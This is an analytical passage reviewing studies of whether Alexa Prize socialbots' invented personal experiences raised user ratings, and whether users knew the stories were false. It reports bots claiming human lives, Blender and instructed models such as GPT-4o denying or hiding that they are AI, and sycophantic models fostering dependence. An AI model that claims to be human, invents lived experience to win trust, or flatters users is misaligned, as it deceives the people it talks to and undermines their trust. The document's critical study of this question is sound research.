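In the laboratory study, sixteen participants, with an average age of 22, used SlugBot for 20 to 30 minutes and then answered questions in writing. They particularly liked the stories told from SlugBot's own perspective. One participant compared SlugBot's dreams to a human's because they were "non-coherent in space and time". SlugBot often apologised for being bad at things. Several participants thought this awkward manner made it more human, but others grew tired of the apologies.

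These comments are the best evidence that people could enjoy a bot's invented thoughts and feelings. However, the researchers had told participants to start with general conversation and try the stories and games afterwards. One participant said they learned from the early conversations what SlugBot could talk about, and then chose simpler topics. People may therefore have enjoyed the later activities more because they had got better at using the bot.

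Bowden and colleagues also suggest that stories and games were popular because they were predictable. In open conversation, participants didn't know what SlugBot would understand, but during a story they only had to say "yeah" now and then. A storytelling bot would have this advantage even if it were dull and had no personality.

The researchers nevertheless recommend that future systems have "their own opinions with personal stories to share". Their ratings don't support a recommendation this strong. The interviews make the idea worth trying, but nobody had yet compared SlugBot with a version that told the same stories about somebody else.

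### Did users who opened up like the bot more?

The randomised test of Magnus's anecdote could have provided the missing comparison, since 319 of the users left a rating, but Ravichander and Black don't report the average rating for each version. Instead, they looked at whether users who disclosed more about themselves gave higher ratings.

The correlation between users' self-disclosure and their ratings was 0.01. The 20% of conversations with the most disclosure averaged 3.14 stars, and the 20% with the least averaged 3.13. Users who responded to the bot's disclosures with their own gave an average of 3.34 stars, compared with 3.27 for other users, but the difference was not statistically significant.

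This result concerns what users said about themselves, so it doesn't show that the anecdotes failed. The anecdote could still have made Magnus more likeable to people who kept their own lives private. The average rating for each version would have been more informative, but with so few ratings, only a large effect would have stood out. If the two groups were equal in size and ratings varied about as much as Sounding Board's, the margin of error on the difference would have been about 0.3 stars.

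Ravichander and Black also cite a more favourable result from outside the competition. In a 2009 study by Timothy Bickmore and colleagues, users enjoyed their conversations more when the system had a backstory.

The lack of a link between disclosure and liking matters because many of the experiments on anecdotes and opinions measured how much users said. The evidence that longer replies indicate a happier user is mixed. Among Gunrock's users, each extra word per reply went with a rating only 0.01 stars higher. Bowden and colleagues found no reliable connection between reply length and ratings for SlugBot. For Chirpy Cardinal, Paranjape and colleagues found that ratings rose until replies averaged about 12 characters and then fell. They suspect this is because their bot had trouble understanding long answers. A user who responds to an anecdote at length may therefore get a reply that ignores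 most of what they said.

### Which parts of Chirpy and Emora did users like?

Chirpy's team used regression to find which modules were associated with higher ratings. They counted the turns each module supplied in a conversation, then estimated how the rating changed with each count, holding the others constant. More turns from the opinion module were associated with higher ratings, as were more turns from the modules for films, the coronavirus and Wikipedia articles, and from one that acknowledged what the user had said. Modules with more scripted content, such as those for films and the coronavirus, had stronger associations with ratings than the opinion module did.

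Paranjape and colleagues don't list Neural Chat among the modules with a statistically significant association with ratings, positive or negative. Their analysis gives no sign that this module's claims to have a social life helped Chirpy's ratings, but it didn't separate those claims from the rest of the module, including its many nonsensical questions.

The researchers recognise that causation may run the other way in some of these associations. Turns from the complaint module were associated with low ratings, for instance, but dissatisfied users are the ones who complain. The opinion module has a similar problem because it handed over to another module when a user's replies became short, so it accumulated turns only while the user seemed interested.

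The topic may also have affected ratings. The opinion module covered only popular, harmless subjects, and in a separate analysis, conversations that mentioned cats, dogs, pizza, ice cream or Minecraft tended to get higher ratings. People who enjoy talking about such subjects may rate a conversation highly whether or not the bot expresses a preference.

Finch and colleagues, the team behind Emora, compared personal conversation with other kinds more directly. Conversations that included Emora's Life component, which covered subjects such as school and work, averaged 3.85 stars, while those that included films, music, virtual reality or sports averaged 3.79. The team called this a "promising indication" that users preferred personal experience, though they used a looser standard of significance than usual (p < 0.10 instead of p < 0.05).

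The difference is only 0.06 stars, and the categories overlap. In the sports component, Emora also claimed personal experiences, such as going to live games, yet the researchers counted it under "Info and Opinions". They left out the pets component because it mixed personal material with facts, and could have excluded sports for the same reason. They also don't say how they treated conversations that included both the Life component and another, such as films. In the Life component, Emora asked users about their lives as well as describing its own, so the ratings can't show whether users liked talking about themselves or hearing about Emora.

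### A randomised test of facts against opinions

Emora's team also ran a randomised test, which produced the most encouraging result for those who thought facts alone were not enough. For three days in early April 2020, half of Emora's users heard a fact-focused opening about the coronavirus, and the other half heard one that the team called opinion-oriented. The rest of the bot stayed the same. Finch and colleagues report an average rating of 3.59 for the factual opening and 3.73 for the opinion-oriented one, again with p < 0.10.

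A gain of 0.14 stars from changing only the opening would be worth having. The result is somewhat uncertain, since a difference this large could appear nearly one time in ten even if users had no preference. But users didn't choose which opening they got, so the result avoids the main weakness of the earlier comparisons.

The name "opinion-oriented" is a little misleading, because the team designed this opening around how the pandemic was affecting the user. In their sample conversation, Emora begins by asking whether the user's life has changed, though it also mentions its favourite video of penguins at a zoo and its friends' search for toilet paper.

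The factual version was also rather grim, since it could tell people the number of confirmed cases and the mortality rate in their region. In April 2020, many users had probably heard enough of this on the news and might have preferred almost any other opening. A better test of whether opinions themselves raise ratings would have compared the bot's opinions with equally interesting facts on a cheerful subject.

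### Athena's personal questions

Athena's researchers ran two longer trials with live users. Bowden and Walker tested "would you rather" questions, such as whether the user would prefer to own a lion or a gorilla, and open-ended hypothetical questions, such as which food the user would make perfectly healthy. After the user answered, Athena gave its own choice.

In each trial, 75% of users got a version of Athena with one type of question, and 25% got a version with neither. The trial of hypothetical questions lasted 14 days. The other was also planned for 14 days, but the researchers stopped it after five because they felt they had enough data. In both trials, they counted only conversations of more than six exchanges.

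They conclude that the questions improved both ratings and conversation length, and the favourable account in *Athena 2.0* seems to be based on this conclusion. The figures don't support it. The table shows average ratings, with the number of conversations in brackets.

| Conversations counted | "Would you rather" trial | Hypothetical trial |
|---|---|---|
| Version without the questions, all conversations | 3.78 (232) | 3.72 (681) |
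| Version with the questions, all conversations | 3.71 (763) | 3.70 (1,980) |
| Version with the questions, at least one asked | 3.94 (313) | 3.84 (804) |
| Version with the questions, at least two asked | 4.27 (111) | 3.92 (282) |
| Version with the questions, at least three asked | 4.38 (51) | 4.03 (104) |

The top two rows compare the groups as the researchers randomly assigned them. In both trials, the version with the questions got very slightly lower ratings, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.709 and p = 0.734). Conversation length did not differ significantly either.

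The higher ratings appeared only after the researchers excluded conversations in which Athena asked few or no questions, and the difference became statistically significant when they required at least two questions. They didn't apply a similar filter to the control group, so they compared the most committed users of one version with everyone who used the other, including people who left soon after the sixth exchange.

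Athena could ask only one question of each type per topic, which made the selection particularly strong. A user who heard two "would you rather" questions must have discussed at least two topics. These conversations averaged 58 exchanges, compared with 22 in the control group. Users who stay that long tend to be satisfied already, so one would expect the pattern in the table even if the questions had no effect.

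The filter discarded the conversations of 652 users who got the "would you rather" version but heard fewer than two questions. If every conversation in the table had a rating, these users gave an average of about 3.6, lower than the control group's 3.78. The filter only divided one group into happier and less happy users.

The number of questions in a conversation also had a correlation of about 0.8 with its length, but only 0.17 with its rating in the "would you rather" trial and 0.10 in the hypothetical one. Bowden and Walker treat the correlation with length as confirmation that the questions were engaging, but a bot that asks questions at intervals will ask more of them in a longer conversation whether or not they are engaging.

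The questions may still have helped, since either trial could have missed a small improvement in ratings. Only about 41% of the users assigned to each version with questions heard one. If hearing a question raised a user's rating by 0.2 stars, the average for the whole group would rise by only about 0.08. Assuming that ratings varied as much as Sounding Board's, the margin of error was about 0.12 stars in the hypothetical trial and about 0.2 in the shorter one.

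It would have been fairer to record, in both versions, when Athena was due to ask its first question, and to limit the comparison to users who reached that point. The two groups would have been alike until then and would have differed only in whether they heard the question.

Even a clear success would not have shown whether the bot's opinions mattered, because the control group got neither the question nor Athena's answer to it. People might enjoy choosing between a lion and a gorilla without caring which one Athena would choose.

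Bowden and Walker print fifteen of the replies users gave when Athena asked how it could be more interesting. One user said "maybe you can tell more about yourself", and another suggested that Athena could have a hobby. More of the users quoted wanted the bot to take an interest in people by asking about their day, their school or work, or their families. The researchers chose which replies to print, so the balance may not be typical, but it fits the results for Gunrock's pet owners and Emora's opening, where the better-liked version asked people about themselves.

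### Why the winners don't settle it

Comparing the winning bots does not resolve these difficulties. Sounding Board relied mainly on interesting content, such as news, film trivia and surprising facts, and its designers called it "content-driven". Of the later winners, Gunrock had a large backstory and Emora had a whole life as a student. If personas raised ratings, one might expect these later winners to score higher.

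| Bot | Average rating from the public | When | Average score in the finals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sounding Board | 3.65 | November to December 2017 | 3.17 |
| Gunrock | 3.65 | January to March 2019 | 3.1 |
| Emora | 3.61 | Last week of the 2020 semifinals | 3.81 |
| Chirpy Cardinal | 3.6 | End of the 2019–20 competition | 3.17 |

Sounding Board and Gunrock had the same average rating from the public, to two decimal places. Fang and colleagues based Sounding Board's on the 43% of 160,210 conversations that users rated. The equal averages show that a bot could do well without an extensive backstory, but not whether Gunrock's persona raised its ratings or a fuller one would have raised Sounding Board's. The bots ran more than a year apart and differed in their topics, scripts and ability to understand what users said.

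The judges' scores are also hard to interpret. As Fang notes, Amazon used more judges in 2018 than in 2017, so the small difference between Sounding Board and Gunrock may be due to the larger panel. In 2020, the judges clearly preferred Emora to Chirpy, but the public had rated the two almost equally. Both bots claimed to have friends and other human experiences, so comparing their scores can't show whether such claims helped.

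Sounding Board also had some personality. In a sample conversation, it says it was "high up in the cloud" when it thought of a joke about Superman's glasses, which came from a Reddit forum for amusing thoughts. It also credits "my friend" with advice from another Reddit forum. During its personality quiz, Sounding Board gave its own answer to each question after the user's, and Fang writes that test users enjoyed the quiz much more as a result. So even the team least interested in a persona found that people liked hearing about the bot, though this feedback was also informal.

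SlugBot had opinions, dreams and a deliberately geeky character, yet its user ratings averaged 3.09 in August 2018, while Gunrock's averaged 3.56 in the last week of that month. SlugBot's persona evidently didn't make up for its other problems, such as its tendency to control the conversation.

Gunrock's team had enough users to test properly whether its backstory raised ratings. The team could have given half of the users the bot's usual backstory answers and the other half a polite reply that turned the question back to the user. If ratings varied as much as Sounding Board's, the team would have needed about 3,100 rated conversations in each group for a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 stars. Gunrock had more than 34,000 conversations in two months, so the test would have been feasible even if users rated fewer than half of them.

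## What can a star rating show about a persona?

A randomised test of Gunrock's backstory could have shown whether it raised ratings, but not necessarily what a higher rating meant. Ratings were optional, and most users didn't leave one. In the test of Magnus's anecdote, only 319 of 1,507 people did, about one in five. Sounding Board's users rated 43% of their conversations.

The people who leave a rating may not be typical. If a bot's story about its dog annoys someone so much that they quit without answering Alexa's request for a rating, the average won't reflect their annoyance. The story could even raise the average by driving away people who would have given one star. A team running an experiment can partly check for this by comparing how many users of each version left a rating.

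### What the scores look like

SlugBot's ratings averaged 3.09, but many users had strong views of it, and ones and fives were especially common. Bowden and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.52, higher than the 1.41 that equal numbers of every score from one to five would give.

An average star rating can hide the effect of a strong persona, which may please some people and irritate others. If SlugBot's dreams had moved equal numbers of users from three stars to five and from three stars to one, the average would not have changed.

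Gunrock's ratings were skewed towards high scores. Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, analysed 3,608 of its conversations about films, each ten turns long. Users gave 44% of them five stars and 11% one star. A user who would already give five stars can't give a higher rating for a better persona. The researchers also mention internal Amazon studies in which people gave several conversations the same score but still had a clear order of preference among them.

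The length of a conversation is a poor predictor of its rating. For SlugBot the correlation was 0.18, so length accounted for about 3% of the variation in ratings.

Experts also disagreed with users' ratings. Liang and colleagues showed an expert 50 of the five-star conversations, and the expert gave 27 of them four stars or fewer. Two researchers then compared about 400 pairs of conversations and chose the one that would make them more likely to come back. They agreed well with each other (kappa of 0.83) but disagreed with the users' ratings on about a third of the pairs. The disagreement was 45%, close to chance, when the users' ratings were one star apart, and 16% when they were four stars apart.

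In one five-star conversation, the user names the whole Harry Potter series and Gunrock fails to recognise it. The bot says it recently enjoyed watching Black Panther and Wonder Woman, and asks for a favourite superhero film. It then misses the answer, Superman, and the user says, "stop i gotta go". Liang and colleagues' software flagged this rating as noise. It may have been, but the user may also have felt generous or liked talking about superheroes. The score doesn't show whether the bot's claim to have seen two films helped.

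Experts can't correct such ratings, because only the user knows whether they want to return. Kim, Levy and Liu (2020), in *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations*, asked annotators at Amazon to estimate users' ratings for 929 conversations. Their estimates had a correlation of only 0.22 with the real ratings. The annotators also scored how satisfied each user sounded, and the average of those scores had a slightly higher correlation, 0.28.

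### Who gives more stars?

Ratings can be biased as well as noisy, and a larger sample helps only with the noise, because random errors tend to cancel out in an average. If people who rate generously are also the ones who listen to a bot's stories, the stories will look popular however many ratings the team collects.

In *Understanding How People Rate Their Conversations*, Papangelis, Chartier and colleagues studied this at Amazon by hiding a personality test in a story that their experimental bot told as its own experience. The bot said it had seen someone who looked sad and had wanted to check on them, but its friend wasn't interested. It then asked whether the user would have gone over. The answer counted towards the user's agreeableness score, and other questions, such as one about parties, measured extraversion.

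The bot offered the story to 760 users, and 532 accepted. Those who accepted and left a rating gave an average of 3.63 stars, compared with 3.00 for those who declined. This gap is larger than the one between SlugBot's stories and its games. Papangelis and colleagues suspect that it arose because agreeable people are more willing both to hear a story and to give a good rating, so it may not show that the story was a success. They couldn't check whether agreeable people were more likely to accept the story, because only people who heard it took the personality test.

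They could check the second part for 195 listeners. Each extra point of agreeableness, on a scale from 0 to 2, was associated with a rating about a third of a star higher. Extraverts also gave higher ratings, but that result could be due to chance. Together, the two traits explained only 4.5% of the variation in ratings. The two-question measure of agreeableness was crude, but most of the variation probably had other causes.

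Random assignment removes this bias, but the noise remains, and overcoming it takes a lot of ratings.

### How many ratings does a test need?

Suppose SlugBot's team had wanted to know whether the Echo dreams raised its average by 0.1 stars. A difference that small could matter in the competition, since the public rated the top two bots of 2020 almost equally. The team gives half of its users a version with the dreams and the other half a version without them. The number of rated conversations it needs for each version is roughly

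$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the ratings and *δ* is the difference to detect. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the team an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. With SlugBot's standard deviation of 1.52, the calculation is 2 × 7.84 × 2.31 / 0.01, or about 3,620.

The two versions together would need about 7,240 rated conversations. If 40% of users left a rating, as in Amazon's story experiment, that would take about 18,000 conversations in total. At the lower rate at which users rated Magnus, it would take about 34,000. SlugBot had a little over 10,000 conversations in August 2018.

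Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of ratings needed. This is a particular problem for a backstory because, as with Athena's questions, many users never encounter it. If only half of users do, a gain of 0.1 stars among them raises the overall average by 0.05 stars, which would take about 14,500 ratings per version to detect.

### What the question leaves out

Even a precise average would measure only how users felt about talking to the bot again. Suppose Emora mentions its dog to three people. One enjoys playing along, one believes there is a dog, and one feels misled but enjoys discussing films. All three could give four stars. The person who believes in the dog can't report having been misled, because they don't know it. If another user takes off a star because of the dog, the team can't tell from the score whether the reason was the dog or a misheard film title.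 The optional spoken comment could reveal the reason, but only if the user thought to mention it.

People may also want to return to a system that serves them badly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants discussed a conflict with either a sycophantic model, which tended to flatter and agree with them, or a less sycophantic one. Those who used the sycophantic model trusted it more, thought its replies were better and were more likely to say they would return. They were also less willing to repair the conflict. Flattery differs from a socialbot's claim to have a dog, but in this case too, asking people whether they would return would not have revealed the harm.

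### Designing by the daily average

Teams still had to use these ratings to make decisions. Chen and colleagues tracked Gunrock's daily and seven-day average ratings and built a dashboard that also showed hourly averages. They had the bot propose highly rated modules first while they worked on the poorly rated ones.

Much of the movement on such a dashboard would have been due to chance. Gunrock had about 500 conversations a day. If 40% of them received a rating, and ratings varied as much as in the film conversations, a day's average could easily be off by 0.2 stars. An hour's average would rest on about eight ratings and could be off by almost a full star. The seven-day average was much steadier, with a margin of error of about 0.07 stars, but it could cover several versions of the bot.

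Rapid updates made randomised experiments difficult, so Chen and colleagues used CausalImpact, a Google software package that estimates what would have happened without a change. On 31 July 2018, they made the book module acknowledge users' preferences. If a user preferred fiction, the bot might say, "I remember reading Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone". The software predicted an average rating of 3.50 without the change, and the actual average was about 3.90, an estimated gain of 0.40 stars (95% interval 0.08 to 0.71).

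Some of the 0.40 increase may be due to faster replies. Only two days before this change, the team had fixed a bug that slowed the bot's replies, and it found that ratings rose significantly after that fix too. The ratings it used to judge the book module started on 26 July, so the period before the change was short, and the bot was slow for most of it. Even without this problem, the estimate couldn't separate the effect of acknowledging the user's answer from the effect of pretending to have read the book. The bot could have acknowledged the answer without pretending, for example by saying "Great, a lot of fiction readers love Harry Potter."

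If a larger change to a bot includes a line about a pretended experience and the average rating goes up, the team may keep the line along with the rest of the change. The bot can accumulate such lines without anyone establishing that users want them.

### A comparison that would isolate pretence

To find out whether users like the pretence itself, a team would need versions of the same bot that differ in nothing else. Suppose the bot is about to ask whether the user has a pet. Four versions could lead into the question like this:

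| Version | What the bot says first |
|---|---|
| Human anecdote | "My dog stole a sandwich at the beach on Saturday." |
| Machine-perspective anecdote | "I dreamed that a dog ran off with my power cord." |
| Anecdote about another person | "Somebody wrote online that their dog stole a sandwich at the beach." |
| No anecdote | "Let's talk about pets for a while." |

The most informative comparison is between the bot's sandwich story and the one about somebody else, because only the owner of the dog changes. If users rated the bot's own story higher, that would be good evidence that they liked the bot claiming a human life. If they rated the two equally, the team could drop the pretence without lowering the bot's ratings. The dream would test whether a character that is openly a machine can do as well, and the version without an anecdote would show whether stories help at all.

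Each version of the bot would need many anecdotes of similar length and quality, because one sandwich story might be funnier than one dream. The stories about other people should be true and come from public sources, so that users don't worry about the bot repeating their own remarks. Each user should stay with one version, so that the bot doesn't claim to have a dog in one conversation and no dog in the next. To avoid the selection problem in the Athena trials, the team should count everyone who reached the point where the anecdote was due.

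If ratings varied as much as SlugBot's did, detecting a difference of 0.1 stars between any two of four versions would take about 14,500 ratings in total. Chirpy Cardinal had around 1,000 conversations a day in 2021, so it could have collected these in about five weeks if 40% of users left a rating. The team could also have asked some users whether the bot had said anything misleading, which star ratings can't show.

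No Alexa Prize team appears to have published such a test. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* reports the closest recent experiment. The researchers randomly assigned people to discuss their career worries with one of three chatbots built on GPT-4o, and analysed answers from 170 of them. One chatbot had no persona. Another could make general remarks about itself, such as that it admired cardiology. The third had an invented life story in which it had overcome a problem like the user's. Participants rated their chatbot from 1 to 7.

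| Question | No persona | General remarks | Invented life story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the user | 4.19 | 4.24 | 5.75 |
| Satisfaction | 4.94 | 4.95 | 5.68 |
| Wish to continue in future | 4.15 | 4.03 | 4.82 |

The general remarks made almost no difference. The life story did better on all three questions, but after the researchers corrected for testing many questions at once, the trend across the three chatbots was statistically significant only for relevance. The trend for wanting to continue, the question closest to Amazon's, could be due to chance.

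It is also unclear what people liked about the life story. They had picked their chatbot's character from a list of five, which may have made them feel better about it. They may also have liked the story's practical advice on how the character had solved the problem. The experiment had no version in which the chatbot gave the same advice but credited it to a real person.

### Do people prefer human-like replies?

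Other recent experiments have tested human-like language more broadly, and the results depend partly on what people use the model for. *HumT DumT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) used GPT-2 to measure how human-like a reply's tone is, comparing its probability after "he said" or "she said" with its probability after "it said". In more than 400,000 examples, the written replies people preferred were less human-like on average.

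The differences were small, however, at about 4% in the dataset where they were largest. Greetings showed a slight difference in the opposite direction, but it was not significant. Cheng and colleagues also trained a model to sound less human and had annotators compare it with the original on 500 prompts. The annotators preferred the new model's reply for 40% of the prompts and the original's for 36%, a difference that could be due to chance.

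People can also prefer an answer without finding it human. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), annotators compared a model's answers with real ones from an online platform. They judged the model's answer less human-like in 93.3% of comparisons but preferred it in 60.4%. Preference may also depend on knowing the source. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), annotators tended to prefer human writing when they could recognise it and machine writing otherwise.

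These results apply only loosely to socialbots. Some of Cheng and colleagues' annotators liked the less human replies because they got to the point. That may suit someone asking for information, but someone chatting about pets isn't looking for a particular answer. People also differ in how human they want a bot to sound. One participant in *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025) wanted human-like text "just to make it not boring", while another said, "It creeps me out a bit when a robot sounds too human."

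Human-like language has done better in open conversation. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. Afterwards, 76.2% said they would prefer a more human-like system. The researchers then randomly varied the chatbot's manner for 2,400 people in six countries. The most human-like version had a name, used emojis and informal language, varied its response times, and was warmer and more curious about the user. People wrote more to it than to the plainest version, but trusted it no more in a game where they could give it points.

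Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had instructed the chatbot not to claim a body or emotions, so it could be more engaging without pretending to have lived a human life. The effects also differed by country. Brazilians became more inclined to use AI again, while Japanese participants became less inclined after talking to a version with the human-like design but not the extra warmth. These national results are tentative because only about 100 people per country used each version.

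The appeal may also fade. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal activity to produce five versions, from one that was cold and formal to one that acted very eager for a relationship. The eager versions joked, simulated emotion and claimed to have had personal experiences. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one version each and had them talk to it every weekday for four weeks.

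After the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. People liked moderate versions best and found the warmer versions no more helpful than the cold ones. The experiment can't show how much the claims of lived experience contributed, because they came with the jokes and the warmth. Alexa Prize users gave their ratings right after conversations that typically lasted a couple of minutes, so they would have reflected the early appeal and little of the decline.

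## Did users know the experiences were invented, and did they mind?

A user could know that a socialbot was a machine and still misjudge whether its stories were true. The opening line identified every bot as an Alexa Prize socialbot, but didn't indicate whether the bot had really done the things it talked about. Users had to judge that for themselves, which was much easier for some claims than for others.

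Obviously false claims were probably less likely to mislead users than plausible ones. Anyone who knows they are talking to a smart speaker can tell that it hasn't been for a walk. It is harder to rule out that it has read a certain book or noticed that many people are feeling down, as Chirpy Cardinal claimed.

People also disagree about what machines are like. The user who asked Athena whether "robots and stuff like you" have birthdays knew it was a robot, but apparently wasn't sure what that implied. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which one in five American adults believed that some AI systems were already sentient. Someone who believes this could know that Chirpy was software and still think it missed its friends.

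### What users' behaviour suggests

In *Let's Chat*, Soper, Pacquetet and colleagues (2022) analysed 8,650 conversations that users had with one of the 2021 finalist bots between June and October of that year. They concluded that users generally knew they were talking to a computer, but some were "more willing to pretend" than others. They inferred this from what people said to the bot, and didn't ask users what they believed.

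Users often treated the bot as a machine. About 35% of their queries were practical, such as asking it to sing or to say who directed Jurassic Park. When the bot asked how their day was going, 9.3% ignored the question and started a new topic, which would be rude with a person. In 38.9% of conversations, the user addressed the bot as "Alexa" at least once, often after a reply that made no sense. Soper and colleagues think such replies reminded people that they weren't talking to a human.

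The other 65% of queries were social and included requests for the bot's opinions, preferences and personal anecdotes. Users may have asked for anecdotes without expecting them to be true, since people also ask for stories they know to be fiction.

Two exchanges about food show how differently users could respond. In one, the bot says it orders from its favourite restaurant whenever it has a craving and asks whether the user does too. The user replies, "I do drive through." In the other, the bot says it ate chicken salad tea sandwiches that day and asks whether the user has heard of them. The user answers, "No, Alexa. How can you eat something? You're a computer."

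The second user clearly didn't believe the bot. The first could have given the same reply whether they believed it, played along or ignored the claim. Counting objections would therefore give only a minimum for the number of users who realized a story was invented, and Soper and colleagues don't report such a count.

The bot spoke in the same voice as the ordinary Alexa assistant. The researchers suggest that the familiar voice may have let some users forget they were talking to a computer, but it could just as easily have reminded them, because Alexa uses the same voice for routine tasks such as setting timers.

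A user who isn't fooled may still dislike the pretence. Soper and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner found that people were unsettled by computers that seemed able to taste food or feel sad, but not by ones that could book a table. If socialbot users felt the same way, the talk of sandwiches could have put them off even if they knew it was invented.

### Did a life story make an agent seem dishonest?

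Bickmore and colleagues asked users about this directly in their 2009 study of backstories. Their agent was an animated exercise counsellor, and 26 people aged 54 to 67 could talk to it every day for up to 37 days. The counsellor told a randomly chosen half of them stories about its own life, and told the other half the same stories about a friend, with little changed except the pronouns.

*What Kind of Stories Should a Virtual Human Swap?* (Gilani, Sheetz and colleagues, 2016) reports that people who heard the first-person stories enjoyed them more and were more likely to talk to the counsellor, but were not significantly more likely to think the counsellor dishonest. After the first conversation, the average dishonesty rating across both groups was 1.69 on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much").

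The versions differed almost only in whose stories they told, so this is good evidence that people can enjoy the pretence itself. However, the people who heard the first-person stories walked less.

The result on dishonesty is harder to interpret. With 13 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference. The counsellor's friend was also fictional, so neither group heard true stories. And people could have given a low dishonesty rating either because they accepted the stories as fiction or because they mistook them for fact.

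Gilani and colleagues ran a related experiment with 60 people, who swapped stories with two characters. Arnold told stories about himself, and Arron told stories about people he knew. Each participant asked each character ten questions people might ask on a first date. One group met animated characters that openly described themselves as virtual. A second met animated characters with human life stories, and a third watched videos of real people telling the same human stories.

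When someone asks the human version of Arnold about celebrities, he describes queuing for the autograph of Hines Ward, an American football player he had admired as a child. The virtual version says it has also talked to Ward and regrets that it can't get an autograph, but still has the conversation logs.

Participants rated Arnold more trustworthy than Arron (3.95 versus 3.55 out of 5), and whether the characters claimed to be human made no significant difference to these ratings. Participants also felt more rapport with Arnold, but only in the versions with human stories. Gilani and colleagues found no sign that people penalized human-like, first-person stories as deceitful.

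These results are tentative too. Trustworthiness was one of 30 personality traits the researchers tested, so a few differences could easily have appeared by chance. Arnold also told all the first-person stories, and participants may have just liked him better. But both experiments are evidence against the idea that people generally resent a machine that talks about an invented past.

### Which claims made people uncomfortable?

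Zhou Yu, whose group had built Gunrock, helped to run two larger surveys. In *Robots-Dont-Cry*, Gros and colleagues asked crowd workers whether a machine could truthfully say a line and how comfortable they would be if it did. The workers judged about half of PersonaChat's character descriptions impossible for a machine but were uncomfortable with only about 30%. They must therefore have accepted at least a fifth of the descriptions despite judging them impossible.

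The researchers also sorted by subject the explanations they had collected from people who gave middling or low ratings. The table gives the average ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, that went with some of these explanations.

| Subject of the explanation | Explanations | Could a machine truthfully say it? | Comfortable with a machine saying it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth, childhood or the past | 6 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
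| Children or pets | 9 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Watching videos, listening to songs and similar | 5 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Relationships | 6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Food | 9 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Feelings or preferences | 25 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Travel, location or physical activity | 7 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Sensitive or rude remarks | 6 | 4.3 | 2.0 |

The table shows what bothered people but not how often, and the numbers are tiny. Gunrock's claim to have watched a film is similar to the claims about videos and songs, which these raters tolerated even though they thought them false. Emora's claim to have a dog fits with the claims about pets, which they disliked most. Emora still won the competition, so either its users felt differently or the dog mattered little to the result.

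Raters could disagree completely about comfort. One chatbot said that it had an older sister who was its best friend. All four raters gave this the lowest possible score for truthfulness. Three also gave it the lowest score for comfort, but the fourth gave it the highest.

The raters saw only two lines of each conversation, and Gros and colleagues warn that people talking to a bot may react differently. A line about a dog could seem creepy in a survey but natural after ten minutes of talking about pets. The survey also led raters to consider whether each claim was possible, which an Alexa user might never have done.

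### What happened when people asked?

Users who were unsure what they were talking to could ask. *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset* (Gros, Li and Yu, 2021) collects more than 2,500 ways of asking, including "You sound like a bot. Are u one?" It treats questions such as "do you have feelings?" and "are you a mother?" separately, because a bot can't fully answer them by confirming that it is a machine. A socialbot needed a backstory for such questions even if the user knew it was a bot.

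In January 2021, the researchers asked two commercial assistants and BlenderBot the robot question in 100 phrasings. They tested BlenderBot both with its usual human personas and with a persona stating that it was a chatbot.

| System | Confirmed that it wasn't human | Claimed to be human | Gave another reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Alexa | 15 | 2 | 83 |
| Google Assistant | 35 | 0 | 65 |
| Blender with human personas | 8 | 70 | 22 |
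| Blender with a chatbot persona | 43 | 28 | 29 |

When asked whether they were human, the assistants usually failed to recognize the question. Blender was trained on conversations between people, who say they are human. Telling it that it was a chatbot helped, but 25 of its replies still described it as both human and a machine. Chirpy Cardinal used a version of Blender in 2021, so it might have contradicted its own opening line unless another part of the bot handled the question.

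These figures don't show how often real users got a straight answer, because the test gave rare phrasings as much weight as common ones. Also, 13 of Alexa's 15 confirmations were the same whimsical line, in which it compared itself to the aurora borealis.

Gros and colleagues then had 96 crowd workers rate possible answers from 1 to 7. "I am a chatbot" scored 5.8 for trustworthiness, the aurora line 3.6 and "I am human" 2.3. The aurora line and the plain answer both scored 4.7 for friendliness. When the chatbot added that its purpose was to help people get things done, its friendliness score rose to 5.5.

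The survey labelled the speaker as a chatbot, so the raters knew that "I am human" was false. They objected to it far more than Bickmore's participants seem to have objected to an invented life story. This may be because people want a factual answer when they ask whether they are talking to a machine, but may be happy to play along with a story.

More recent models could also give false answers if their instructions encouraged it. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), researchers told GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 to keep up a human persona, then gave each model five questions or demands, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. None of the 300 replies disclosed that it came from an AI.

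### How people judge a language model's feelings

Language models can now talk about feelings much more fluently than the socialbots did, but many adults remain sceptical. Almost everyone interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) thought that chatbots only simulated empathy. Most thought that a machine could recognise their feelings but couldn't share or care about them. One participant called a chatbot's response an "amalgamation of many people's different experiences". That description also fits SlugBot, which took its opinions and some of its memories from crowd workers.

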